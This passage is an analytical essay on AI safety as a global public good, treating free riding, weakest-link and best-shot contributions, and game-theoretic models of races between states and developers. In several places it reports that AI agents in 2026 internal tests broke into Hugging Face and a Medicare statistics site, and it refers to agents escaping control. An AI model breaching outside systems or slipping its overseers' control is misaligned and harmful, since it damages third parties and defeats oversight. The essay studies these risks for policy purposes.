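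Some precautions probably meet even the higher threshold. Testing whether a new model would help someone make a contagious pathogen costs very little compared with an epidemic. The United States and China both have good selfish reasons to want such tests, and each can require them of developers in its own territory without a treaty. If either government fails to do so, it is more likely because it doubts the danger or because companies have lobbied against the rule than because it is free riding.

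The undersupply argument is strongest for expensive precautions that benefit the world by more than they cost, but not by so much that one country would pay for them alone. For example, keeping a valuable model off the market for a year could cost its developer billions of dollars, and the developer's government might worry about losing ground to a rival. Such a delay could easily benefit the world by twice its cost and still benefit the United States by less than its cost.

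Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may act as a privileged group, for example by enforcing safety standards that mainly serve their own interests but also benefit everyone else. But they add that powers acting separately could encourage a race. Having two powers that could each provide safety alone also creates a problem that would not arise with only one. Each would provide it if it were sure the other would not, so each has a reason to wait.

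A leading AI company is a less likely candidate, at least for the worst risks. A company can lose no more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $20 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a twentieth of the loss. The people who run the company would also be in danger, which gives them a real motive to be careful. But a selfish executive would count only their own life, and perhaps their family's, out of more than eight billion.

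### Which parts of AI safety are public goods?

People use "AI safety" for both an outcome, a low risk of disaster, and the many things that help bring it about. These can be different kinds of good, and the same thing can change from one kind to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of radio, which anyone with a receiver could once pick up, whereas digital broadcasters can exclude people who have not paid. Kaul and Mendoza go further in *What are global public goods?* and argue that whether a good is public or private, and global or national, is usually a policy choice.

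| Part of AI safety, or related good | What kind of good it is | Could someone choose otherwise? |
|---|---|---|
| A low risk of worldwide catastrophe | Global public good | No |
| Findings of safety research | Global public good once published | Yes, by keeping them secret or patenting them |
| Evaluation tools | Public good or club good | Yes, and publishing a test can spoil it |
| Security for model weights | Private equipment with a public benefit | Hardly, since the benefit spreads by itself |
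| Access to AI | Usually a club good | Yes, by publishing the weights |

Of these, a low risk of catastrophe fits the definition best. If the risk of an uncontrollable AI system or an engineered epidemic falls, it falls for everybody, and countries that did not pay for the reduction cannot be excluded from it. A country also cannot refuse the good or choose a different amount of it. A poor country with many untreated diseases might accept more risk than a rich one in exchange for faster medical research, but both have to live with the same worldwide risk. This is a reason to give poorer countries a say in how cautious developers should be, even if the United States and China could pay for all the precautions themselves.

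Safety research is a public good only after someone publishes it. A proven method for detecting deception in a model is an idea, so any number of developers can use it at once. But before it is published, the company that found it can keep it to itself, and may want to if it would also help competitors build more capable models.

Evaluation tools are harder to classify. Many people can run a test for dangerous abilities at the same time, and its owner can give it away or restrict it. If the questions are public, models may memorise them, which makes the test useless. Testers in different countries may therefore do better to share their questions only with one another, which would make the questions a club good. They could still publish their methods for writing good tests, since the methods do not reveal the answers.

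Security for model weights is partly a private good and partly a public one. It serves the company that pays for it, and if it works, it also makes everyone else safer, including rival companies, because no thief has a copy of the model. Safeguards within a model also have private and public benefits. A developer can charge customers for a coding agent that does not delete their files, but it cannot charge the rest of the public for the benefit of an agent that does not break into their banks.

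Access to AI is separate from AI safety, and it is usually a club good. Companies can turn customers away, and governments can exclude whole countries with export restrictions. Publishing a model's weights makes exclusion much harder, but the developer loses control over misuse. Releasing the weights of a very capable model may therefore increase one public good, access, while reducing another, safety.

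C2 is therefore true of the outcome but only sometimes true of the means. Some AI safety work doesn't need an international programme. Blomquist and colleagues warn that international agreements waste time and resources when individual organisations could do the work effectively on their own. For example, a national law can require better locks at an AI company. But the government that can pass the law receives only part of the benefit, so an international difficulty remains.

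### Do companies already profit from safety?

A sceptic about C3 could say that developers have plenty of reasons to invest in safety, and that they do invest in it. A bank will not buy an AI agent that sometimes sends money to the wrong account. Accidents lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and stricter laws, and careful companies may find it easier to hire the best researchers.

Companies can expect to earn back some of the cost of safety that customers notice because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, making a model more reliable also makes it a better product. Other precautions, such as incident response plans and tools that let outsiders audit a model, are easier to separate from the quality of the product, which probably makes them harder to sell. Customers may never find out, for example, whether a developer has a good plan for dealing with an AI agent that escapes its control.

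The incidents of 2026 illustrate the gap. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare statistics site were taking part in internal tests, so no paying customer was relying on them to behave. OpenAI had commercial reasons to prevent both breaches, since either was likely to embarrass it, but those reasons were not enough. The breaches show that the people who need protection may have no commercial relationship with the developer that could protect them. Two failures are too few to measure the general shortfall, and a company can have an accident even when it spends a sensible amount on prevention.

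The total that companies spend on safety also doesn't establish whether there is a shortfall. The large state in the table buys two units for purely selfish reasons, but nobody buys six more that would be worth their cost. To show that there is no shortfall, the sceptic would have to show that the precautions companies decided against were not worth their cost, even counting the benefits to everyone else.

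Developers may also keep safety methods secret for profit. If customers prefer safer models, a developer with a better method gains an advantage by withholding it, even though competitors could use it too at very little extra cost. Blomquist and colleagues note that companies may do less research if they have to give away the results, so requiring them to share all their safety research might not help. Public funding avoids this problem by paying researchers whose results are open from the start. This is a good argument for the research funds that IDAIS proposed, whether or not a third of all AI research and development is the right amount.

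### Does a shared duty let developers off?

Blomquist and colleagues raise an objection to their own framework. If safety is everybody's job, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may find it easier to deny any special responsibility for it. People now reasonably expect leading developers and powerful states to act first, and calling safety a global public good could weaken that expectation. Blomquist and colleagues also describe a complaint from climate politics, where critics say that treaties have used the language of shared goods to impose uniform duties on countries that contributed very unequally to the problem.

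Samuelson's condition determines how much safety is worth buying but not who should pay for it, and the objection is about the latter. Suppose a company plans a dangerous test that would earn it 1 and cause each of ten states an expected harm of 0.3. Cancelling the test would cost the company 1 and be worth 3 to the states together, like a unit of safety in the earlier example. The states could pay the company to cancel, or a law could forbid the test, and the total gain would be 2 either way. But it seems unfair to make people pay a company not to endanger them. It is also unwise, because other companies could then plan dangerous tests to collect the payment.

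Who should pay for AI safety depends on whether the risk can be traced to a particular developer. A developer should pay to make its own models safe and should compensate people harmed when it fails to do so. Basic research, monitoring and emergency plans protect against systems that nobody has built yet or whose makers are unknown, so no particular developer can be charged for them, and it makes sense for states to share the cost. IDAIS divided the work in roughly this way. Developers would have to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, while governments and philanthropists would fund the research. Climate diplomats call the general idea "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that every country has duties and some have heavier ones.

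Even if the main duty falls on developers, the problem is still partly international, because some government has to enforce that duty. The obvious one is the government of the country where the developer works. That government may gain jobs, tax revenue and military strength from the company, while much of the harm would fall on foreigners. If it counts the company's gain of 1 as its own and expects to suffer only 0.3, it has a selfish reason to let the test go ahead. The other nine states could then soundly claim that the developer ought to pay, but they would have no court or regulator of their own that could make it do so.

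## Does global safety depend on the weakest, the best or the combined effort?

Samuelson's condition gives the efficient amount of a public good if a unit is equally useful whoever provides it. Some parts of AI safety meet this assumption, but many do not. Sometimes the least careful developer or the most successful laboratory matters far more than the rest. So even if AI safety is a global public good, that does not settle which countries have to cooperate or what they have to do.

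### Sums, minimums and maximums

Economists used to assume that contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared that assumption with two alternatives. If x₁ is the first party's contribution, x₂ the second's, and so on, and X is the level of the good that everyone enjoys, the possible rules are:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
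- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Suppose three developers make efforts of 2, 5 and 9. The shared level of safety is 16 under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule. If the middle developer raises its effort from 5 to 8, the sum rises by 3, but the minimum and maximum do not change.

Hirshleifer found that free riding causes less undersupply of weakest-link goods than of goods that depend on the sum of contributions, even though any one party can spoil a weakest-link good. Undersupply is worse for best-shot goods. Suppose ten identical states must each spend 1 to raise a weakest-link good by one unit, which is worth b to each of them. Together they pay 10 and gain 10b, so the unit is worth buying if b is more than 1. Each state pays 1 and gains b, so it is also willing to pay if b is more than 1, provided the others pay too. A state that holds back lowers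 the level for itself as well as for everyone else. With a best-shot good, one state pays 1 and all ten gain b. The unit is then worth buying if b is more than 0.1, but no state will buy it alone unless b is more than 1, and even then each may wait for another to do it.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) ran experiments in which people chose their contributions one after another. The results strongly confirmed this ordering.

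The favourable result for weakest-link goods depends on the parties wanting similar amounts. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two parties who want different amounts. Each has a level beyond which it will not contribute, however much the other does, and both end up contributing the lower of the two amounts. If one developer would stop at 3 and another at 8, the overall level of safety is 3. The keener developer gains nothing by doing more itself, so it has to persuade, pay or compel the other to do more. This case is probably more realistic for AI, because developers and governments disagree so much about how dangerous their systems are.

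### Barrett's classification

The economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to relations between states in the 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* and added two kinds of good, mutual restraint and coordination. Mutual restraint requires countries to agree not to do something, and coordination requires them to agree to do something in the same way. The examples below come from the book and from Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Alignment, in the third column, means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

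| Kind of good | Barrett's example | Closest case in AI | What cooperation has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Eradicating smallpox | Preventing a catastrophic release | Help for laggards |
| Best shot | Inventing a polio vaccine | A breakthrough in alignment | Funding for a leader |
| Sum | Slowing climate change | Monitoring and research funding | A way to share the burden |
| Mutual restraint | Not using nuclear weapons | Not building a dangerous system | A binding limit |
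| Coordination | A common language for pilots and air traffic controllers | Standards for testing models | An agreed standard |

A 2016 essay from the research group AI Impacts was an early attempt to apply Barrett's scheme to AI, specifically to "friendly AI", a safe superintelligence that benefits humanity. The essay classed the technical work of making such a system safe as a best-shot good, which some government would probably try to provide if states were not racing. Restraint seemed harder to achieve, because each government would be tempted to keep the benefits for its own country or its allies, and fear that a rival would do so could start a race in which safety suffered. As a reason for some hope, it cited the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which arose partly because governments understood how bad a nuclear war would be.

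The distinction between technical work and restraint has held up well, but the essay's picture of who builds AI has not. The essay is deliberately about a future in which governments lead development, although companies led it then and still do. It also says that superintelligence might take decades, by which time India, Brazil and Russia might rival the United States. But computing power is concentrated in the United States and China, and AI agents have already broken into outside organisations, so it is no longer safe to plan on a wide spread of power or a wait of decades. Competition between several companies also creates a weakest-link problem that the essay does not address.

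### The least careful developer

Suppose that five companies each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. A year passes safely only if none of them causes one, so the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If four of the companies cut their chance to 0.1%, the joint chance falls to 1 − (0.999⁴ × 0.98), or about 2.4%, and most of that comes from the fifth company. Over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe would be a little over 21%, compared with just under 5% if the fifth company matched the others.

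This is close to a weakest-link good without quite being one, because the four careful companies did remove three quarters of the danger. Hirshleifer's correction gives a formula for such intermediate cases. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, this is the sum rule. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, it is the weakest-link rule. With weights in between, every contribution counts, but the smallest counts most. At the start of the example, halving any company's risk would have been equally useful. After four companies have improved, halving the fifth company's risk does about twenty times as much good as halving that of one of the others. The four careful companies might therefore do more for safety by spending their next million dollars on the fifth company's safety than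 on their own.

The number of companies matters too. Ten companies with a 2% chance each would have a combined chance of about 18%. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper about insuring frontier AI, makes the same point and concludes that developers need to police one another or share information. It argues that they also have a commercial motive to do so, because an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident could make the public lose trust in the whole industry.

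These figures hold only if the companies' risks are independent. If all five used the same flawed training method, they might fail together. If they always failed together, the chance of a failure would be only 2%, and a company that found the flaw could protect everybody by publishing the solution. The problem would then be closer to a best-shot good. Real developers probably share only some of their risks, since they use similar methods but have different security and managers.

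The eradication of smallpox shows that helping countries that lag behind can bring large benefits but still be hard to fund. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett estimates the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year, after international assistance of $98 million in total. At a discount rate of 3%, that assistance returned 459 times its cost. Rich countries that had long been free of smallpox gained because they could stop vaccinating. Yet the campaign nearly failed. The poor countries where the disease survived paid two thirds of the cost of eliminating it there, and Barrett describes the voluntary contributions from abroad as miserly.

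For AI, help would work best where the laggard is willing to take precautions but unable to. A small developer may want to protect its models but lack the security staff, which another company or a government could lend. Lending staff would change little at a company that considers the precautions pointless. That company would need a stronger reason to take them, such as a law or a payment.

A strict weakest-link good needs every country to cooperate, but AI safety does not need that many. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, notes that the world could slow climate change without Monaco or Montenegro, because they emit so little. Most countries are in a similar position with frontier AI, because they have no developer and too few large computers to train a dangerous system. For now, then, only a small group has to cooperate. That group would grow if training became much cheaper, or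 if theft or open releases spread dangerous models to more countries.

Countries that cannot influence the laggard can still limit the damage. Because no country can count on the others to stop a bioterrorist attack, Barrett expects governments to spend less on prevention and more on measures such as vaccine stockpiles. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies have done roughly the reverse. Their policies concentrate on testing models and restricting their use, and neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a registry where each of them would file plans in advance, stating what would make them act and what they would do. Such plans would be useful even if the least careful developer never filed one.

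### A breakthrough in alignment

A reliable method for aligning powerful AI would be a best-shot good, because one team could find it and everyone could then use it. Barrett's example is the polio vaccine. A private American foundation paid for the research on both main vaccines, and the whole world uses them. The benefit to the United States alone was greater than the cost, so nobody needed a treaty. If the same is true of alignment, the best international policy may be to make sure a capable leader has enough money and then not interfere.

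Leaders tend to work on their own problems, though. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of global research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people. An American or Chinese laboratory has strong reasons to keep its model from escaping, but weaker ones to make it refuse dangerous requests in a language that few of its customers speak. Countries that would benefit from this neglected work could pay for it jointly, as European countries do for the particle physics laboratory CERN.

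A discovery also protects people only if developers use it. The polio vaccine was a best-shot good, but eradicating polio is a weakest-link good because the virus can return from any country where it survives. Alignment could have the same two stages. If a safe training method made models slower or more expensive, the least careful developer might not adopt it, and people would still be at risk.

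Some evidence suggests that adoption of safety methods is already the bigger obstacle. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on priorities for AI safety research. They concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods would not be enough unless developers had stronger incentives to use them. This seems right for the 2026 incidents that involved poor isolation and slow detection, but less clearly so for more capable future systems, for which nobody yet has a reliable method.

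### Shared costs, limits and standards

Research funding and monitoring depend more on countries' combined effort. A million dollars from Canada buys about as much research as a million dollars from Japan, and each additional country that watches for AI-enabled attacks adds something to what the others know. Barrett points out that as one country contributes more, further contributions become less valuable to the rest, so they may cut their own. An agreed formula makes such cuts harder. The World Health Assembly, in which the world's governments set health policy, used one to raise about a third of the outside money for smallpox eradication, with each country's share based on the UN's scale of contributions.

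Not building a dangerous system resembles a weakest-link good, because one breach may be enough to ruin it. The usual reason for failure is different, though. Smallpox survived in some countries because their governments lacked the means to eliminate it, whereas a developer has to choose to spend heavily on building a frontier model. Financial help therefore matters less, and the parties need a limit that binds them all. Barrett classes restraint as cheap to finance but difficult to enforce.

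Enforcement is usually easier in small groups. In Barrett's example, the United States and Canada can each promise to stop polluting the Great Lakes as long as the other does. Each country's threat to resume polluting is believable because neither wants to clean up alone. With many countries, the threat is less believable because those that abandon the agreement to punish one cheat also lose everyone else's cooperation. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where a limit would mainly have to hold between two governments, if they could check each other's compliance.

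Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes restraint harder. Mengesha cites experiments, designed with climate change in mind, in which groups could avoid a catastrophe by contributing enough together. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted it to succeed. AI developers face a similar uncertainty because nobody knows which system would be the first that people could not control. An agreement could set a limit on something measurable, such as the computing power used in training or the result of a particular test. The limit would be partly arbitrary, but each side would know when it had been crossed.

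A critic can also ask whether such a limit benefits everyone. Anomaly thinks Barrett stretches the idea of a public good too far by applying it to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, because many people do not want those bans. On this view, a public good is an outcome that people recognise as beneficial whatever their moral commitments. A limit on systems that could escape all human control plausibly fits this definition, but a worldwide ban on AI companions would not, because many people like them and the objections are partly moral.

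Coordination is usually the easiest kind of cooperation because each country gains by doing what the others do. Pilots and controllers on international flights need a common language, for example, and no country benefits from a rule that prevents this. Shared formats for AI tests would have a similar appeal because a regulator in London could use a result from Seoul without repeating the test. But it is much easier to agree on how to measure a danger than on how much of it to accept. A developer whose model is about to fail a test would want a lower pass mark, and its government might support it, so pass marks, unlike formats, need enforcement.

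### What rivals can safely share

Sharing a safety method can also help a rival build more powerful AI. For example, many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful. Blomquist and colleagues call this problem "safety-capability entanglement" and add that some safety measures may need advanced capabilities to work. The more a safety breakthrough also improves capabilities, the less willing its owner will be to share it.

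The risks of cooperation between rivals depend on the kind of work. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked at four areas and asked whether cooperation would advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or give somebody a chance to do harm. They judged cooperation easier on verification research and the writing of shared protocols than in the other two areas.

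Verification means checking a developer's claim, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. This need not improve the model, but it could expose details of chips or data centres, and a partner could hide a weakness in the checking system in order to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Protocols include common definitions of an AI incident and standards for protecting model weights. They mostly contain what all sides already know, though states and companies have often used standards bodies to promote their own interests.

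The two harder areas are shared infrastructure and methods for evaluating models. A joint computing centre could run safety experiments, but its computers could also be used to train dangerous systems. Evaluations carry a less obvious risk, because good testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and their techniques can also make models more capable. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Tests for biological or chemical weapons skills can also reveal what a government knows about such weapons. Tests for bias or false statements and general software for running evaluations are much safer to share.

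These judgements about risk come from researchers who mostly work on AI safety and governance and who did not try to measure the benefits of each kind of cooperation. But there is a useful precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

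In 2026 the Singapore contributors similarly agreed that research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least where it does not involve sensitive intellectual property. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as from Alibaba and Huawei. They asked political leaders and companies to agree to share information and do research together. Their agreement shows that specialists from rival countries can settle on a common list of problems, but it does not commit their employers or governments to share the answers, which hold most of the commercial and military value.

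A government that found a reliable way to control powerful AI would therefore face a harder decision about whether to share it than the United States faced with its nuclear safety devices. Sharing the method could prevent an accident in a rival's laboratory that would harm people everywhere. But a rival that trusted its control over its models might build more powerful ones sooner and use them against the government that had helped it.

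## Do competing states take too little care?

A free rider skips a precaution to avoid paying for it. A state in a race may also skip it for fear of losing the lead. If it spends six months testing a model, its rival may use those months to overtake it, and the rival has the same worry. Both may then accept a risk that neither wants. Rivalry could therefore make C3, the premise that states acting alone take too few precautions, true even of precautions that cost little money.

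### A race between two states

Suppose two states are racing for an advantage in AI that is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each can be careful or go fast. If only one goes fast, it wins with probability 0.9. If both make the same choice, each wins with probability 0.5. Each state that goes fast also adds an independent 10% chance of a catastrophe, which destroys the prize and leaves each side with a loss of L.

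Two careful states each expect 50. If only one state goes fast, it avoids a catastrophe 90% of the time and then wins 90% of the time, so it expects 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.1L, or 81 − 0.1L. Its careful rival expects 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 − 0.1L, or 9 − 0.1L. If both go fast, they avoid a catastrophe 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the time, and each expects 0.81 × 50 − 0.19L, or 40.5 − 0.19L.

| A state's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
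|---|---|---|
| **It is careful** | 50 | 9 − 0.1L |
| **It goes fast** | 81 − 0.1L | 40.5 − 0.19L |

Both states do better if both are careful than if both go fast, whatever L is. But each chooses for itself. Against a careful rival, a state does better by going fast if 81 − 0.1L is more than 50, so if L is below 310. Against a fast rival, it does better by going fast if 40.5 − 0.19L is more than 9 − 0.1L, so if L is below 350. The limit is higher against a fast rival mainly because that rival may cause a catastrophe anyway, so going fast too adds only 9 percentage points to the risk instead of 10.

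If L is below 310, each state does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With L at 200, for example, two careful states would get 50 each, but either could get 61 by going fast alone, so both go fast and end up with 2.5. A promise to be careful is unreliable because each state would gain by breaking it. The states need enforcement, and with L at 200, a penalty of more than 13.5 for going fast would make being careful the better choice whatever the rival does.

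When L is between 310 and 350, each state is careful only if it expects the other to be, which makes this an assurance game. With L at 330, a state gets 50 if both are careful and 48 if it alone goes fast, so it has no reason to go fast when it expects its rival to be careful. If it expects its rival to go fast, it will too, because it gets −22.2 by going fast and −24 by being careful. It is willing to be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 47% likely to be. Each state needs some way to see that the other is being careful, but they don't need penalties.

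If the loss L is above 350, each state does better by being careful, whatever the other does, and neither needs a treaty. But one of them may underestimate L. If one state thinks L is 400 and the other thinks it is 200, the first will be careful and the second will go fast, leaving both with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Shared evidence might be enough to prevent that. So whether two governments need enforcement, reassurance or only better information depends on how large they believe the loss would be.

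The limits also depend on other beliefs, even though it may seem obvious that a state would lose more than three and a half times as much in a catastrophe that threatened human survival as it could ever win.

| Change to the game | Going fast always pays if L is below | Care always pays if L is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 310 | 350 |
| Each fast state adds a 5% risk, not 10% | 710 | 750 |
| Losing the race costs 100, not nothing | 720 | 800 |
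| A lone fast state wins with probability 0.6, not 0.9 | 40 | 50 |

A government that puts the risk from going fast at 0.1% will take it unless a catastrophe would be about 400 times as bad as winning would be good. The UN's Scientific Panel declined to give a probability for severe loss of control, so two governments could read the same evidence honestly and still reach very different estimates of the risk. A government that fears a rival's victory also has more reason to gamble. But states have little reason to cut corners if doing so gives only a slight advantage.

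### How much safety a leader can afford

Real developers can also choose levels of care between careful and fast. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each choose a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, while a disaster leaves everyone with 0. Here e measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

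Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. In equilibrium, when no team could do better by changing its own choice, the leader's level of safety is

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. To overtake the leader, the next team would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two amounts are equal when s is Δ/e, and a leader that took any more care would tempt the other team to overtake it. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster, even though it knows it is ahead.

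The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive also cover teams that know less. If μ is 2, so that teams can differ in capability by twice as much as any team could gain by cutting corners, the chances of disaster are:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
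| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

Enmity between teams makes a race more dangerous, and an extra team usually does too. (Extra teams can help when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.) More surprisingly, knowing how capable the teams are also makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and one that knows a rival is close behind cannot take much care without endangering its lead, whereas a team that knows nothing cannot tell whether a risk would be worth taking.

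The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the assumption that each increase in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. That is unlikely to be true of precautions that take little effort, such as isolating a test properly. The model also assumes that the highest score always wins, and relaxing that assumption changes the result about knowledge.

### What rivals know about each other

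Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model for a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the chance that state 1 wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the race's "decisiveness". A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then buys a large chance of victory.

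Decisiveness also affects whether secrecy is safer. States may compete less hard if they learn that they are far apart, but may both cut corners if they learn that they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, a race in which the states know each other's capabilities is safer than one in which each knows only its own when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is higher.

The race for the atomic bomb fits the claim about decisiveness quite well. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States and Britain were much surer that a bomb would work. American work became secret, and spending rose enormously. In 1945 the United States went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had once feared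 that it might ignite the atmosphere. The team's calculations had shown that this was improbable, but some members still worried.

The missile race of the 1950s is a less convincing example. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American build-up to this mistake, and suggest that accurate information might have prevented it. But the United States kept building after it learned in 1961 that it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union only 4, and by 1965 it had produced more than 1,000. The number of missiles is also a poor measure of how carefully a state builds them.

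AI now resembles the dangerous case in some respects. Companies publish test scores for their released models, the best American and Chinese models are close, and much of the progress comes from improving methods that already work, which suggests a fairly decisive race. The theoretical models of such races concern knowledge of a rival's capability, whereas states in an assurance game need to know about a rival's precautions, so this danger isn't necessarily an argument against the transparency that the UN and many safety researchers want. An inspector could confirm that a developer had isolated its tests and secured its weights without revealing how good its next model was. This would be harder when the precaution is itself a test of what the model can do.

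Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. Each side then takes less care, because its own caution does less good if the other side is reckless. This assumption seems more realistic for AI, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before anyone had won the race.

### Close races and desperate laggards

A leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model is always safer with a bigger lead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that whether a bigger lead makes the leader safer depends on how desperate its rival is. In their model, two states gradually learn more about a risky technology. At each stage, a state can wait, use a version it understands fairly well, or use a more powerful one that is more likely to cause a disaster for both. Each state would rather lose the race than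 suffer the disaster, but waiting gives its rival a chance to win.

If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of success, the laggard waits. Catching up then increases the danger, because it gives the laggard a reason to compete. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on technology it barely understands. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better and still hope to win.

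The models differ in how a laggard can win. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins, so the leader can choose a level of safety that makes overtaking pointless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that gambles may still win. AI is probably more like the second model, since nobody knows exactly which research project will produce the next large advance. If so, a policy that keeps a hostile and capable rival just behind could be more dangerous than a tie or a very large gap. Stafford and colleagues think it may be more effective for other countries to reduce enmity, or to dissuade both sides from using a particularly dangerous technology, than simply to help the laggard catch up.

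Their model also helps analyze the problem of sharing safety methods with a rival. Making a technology safer can lead states to use it when they would otherwise have held back. Economists call this risk compensation, and it also happens in the two-state game. Suppose L is 400 and each fast state adds a 10% risk. Then both states are careful, and there is no catastrophe. If a safety breakthrough halves the risk to 5%, both go fast, and the chance of a catastrophe rises from zero to nearly 10%. A breakthrough that cut the risk to 1% would leave a chance of about 2%.

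This suggests that a half-finished safety method is a poor substitute for an agreement, but safety research is still worth doing. If both states are already going fast, any reduction in the risk helps, and if both are careful, they lose the other benefits of the technology while they wait. Safety research and an agreement can also go together. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology in return. Both sides can have a selfish reason to keep such a pact, but when the rewards of winning are high, whether it can work depends on how far ahead the leader is.

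### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Some people instead conclude from the danger of racing that a careful country should try to win by a wide margin. A country can spend a year on testing and still finish first if it is two years ahead, but not if it is two weeks ahead. The formula s = Δ/e supports this. In a statement on the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Anthropic called for democratic societies to lead in AI and said governing the supply of chips was part of this. Its head, Dario Amodei, still holds a version of this view. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy.

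A cruder version of the argument is that a country should drop safety rules to get ahead. In the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that this makes sense only if the lead would last, the rules slow developers down, and racing without rules would make the country more secure. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up lasting protection for a temporary advantage. Clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. And a country that races without safeguards makes it easier for its enemies to get tools for propaganda and biological weapons, and ends up using systems it cannot control.

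Abiri's claim about innovation is the weakest of these. Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD, but a carmaker does not usually lose the whole market by taking an extra six months over a new model. Some precautions in AI consist of waiting, and greater clarity does not remove that delay. If safety never slowed development, states would not face a dilemma in the first place.

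The objection about how long a lead lasts is much stronger, and it applies to Amodei's version too. Stanford HAI put the gap in test scores at 2.7% in March 2026, so it had hardly widened. That figure doesn't measure time, but open models trail the best closed ones by three to six months, which gives some idea of how long a leader has. Amodei wants to gain a year or two. On these figures, a leader that stopped alone to do that much safety work would lose its lead well before it finished. The United States has far more computing power than China, which might let it lengthen its lead, but it would have to do that without cutting corners before it could stop.

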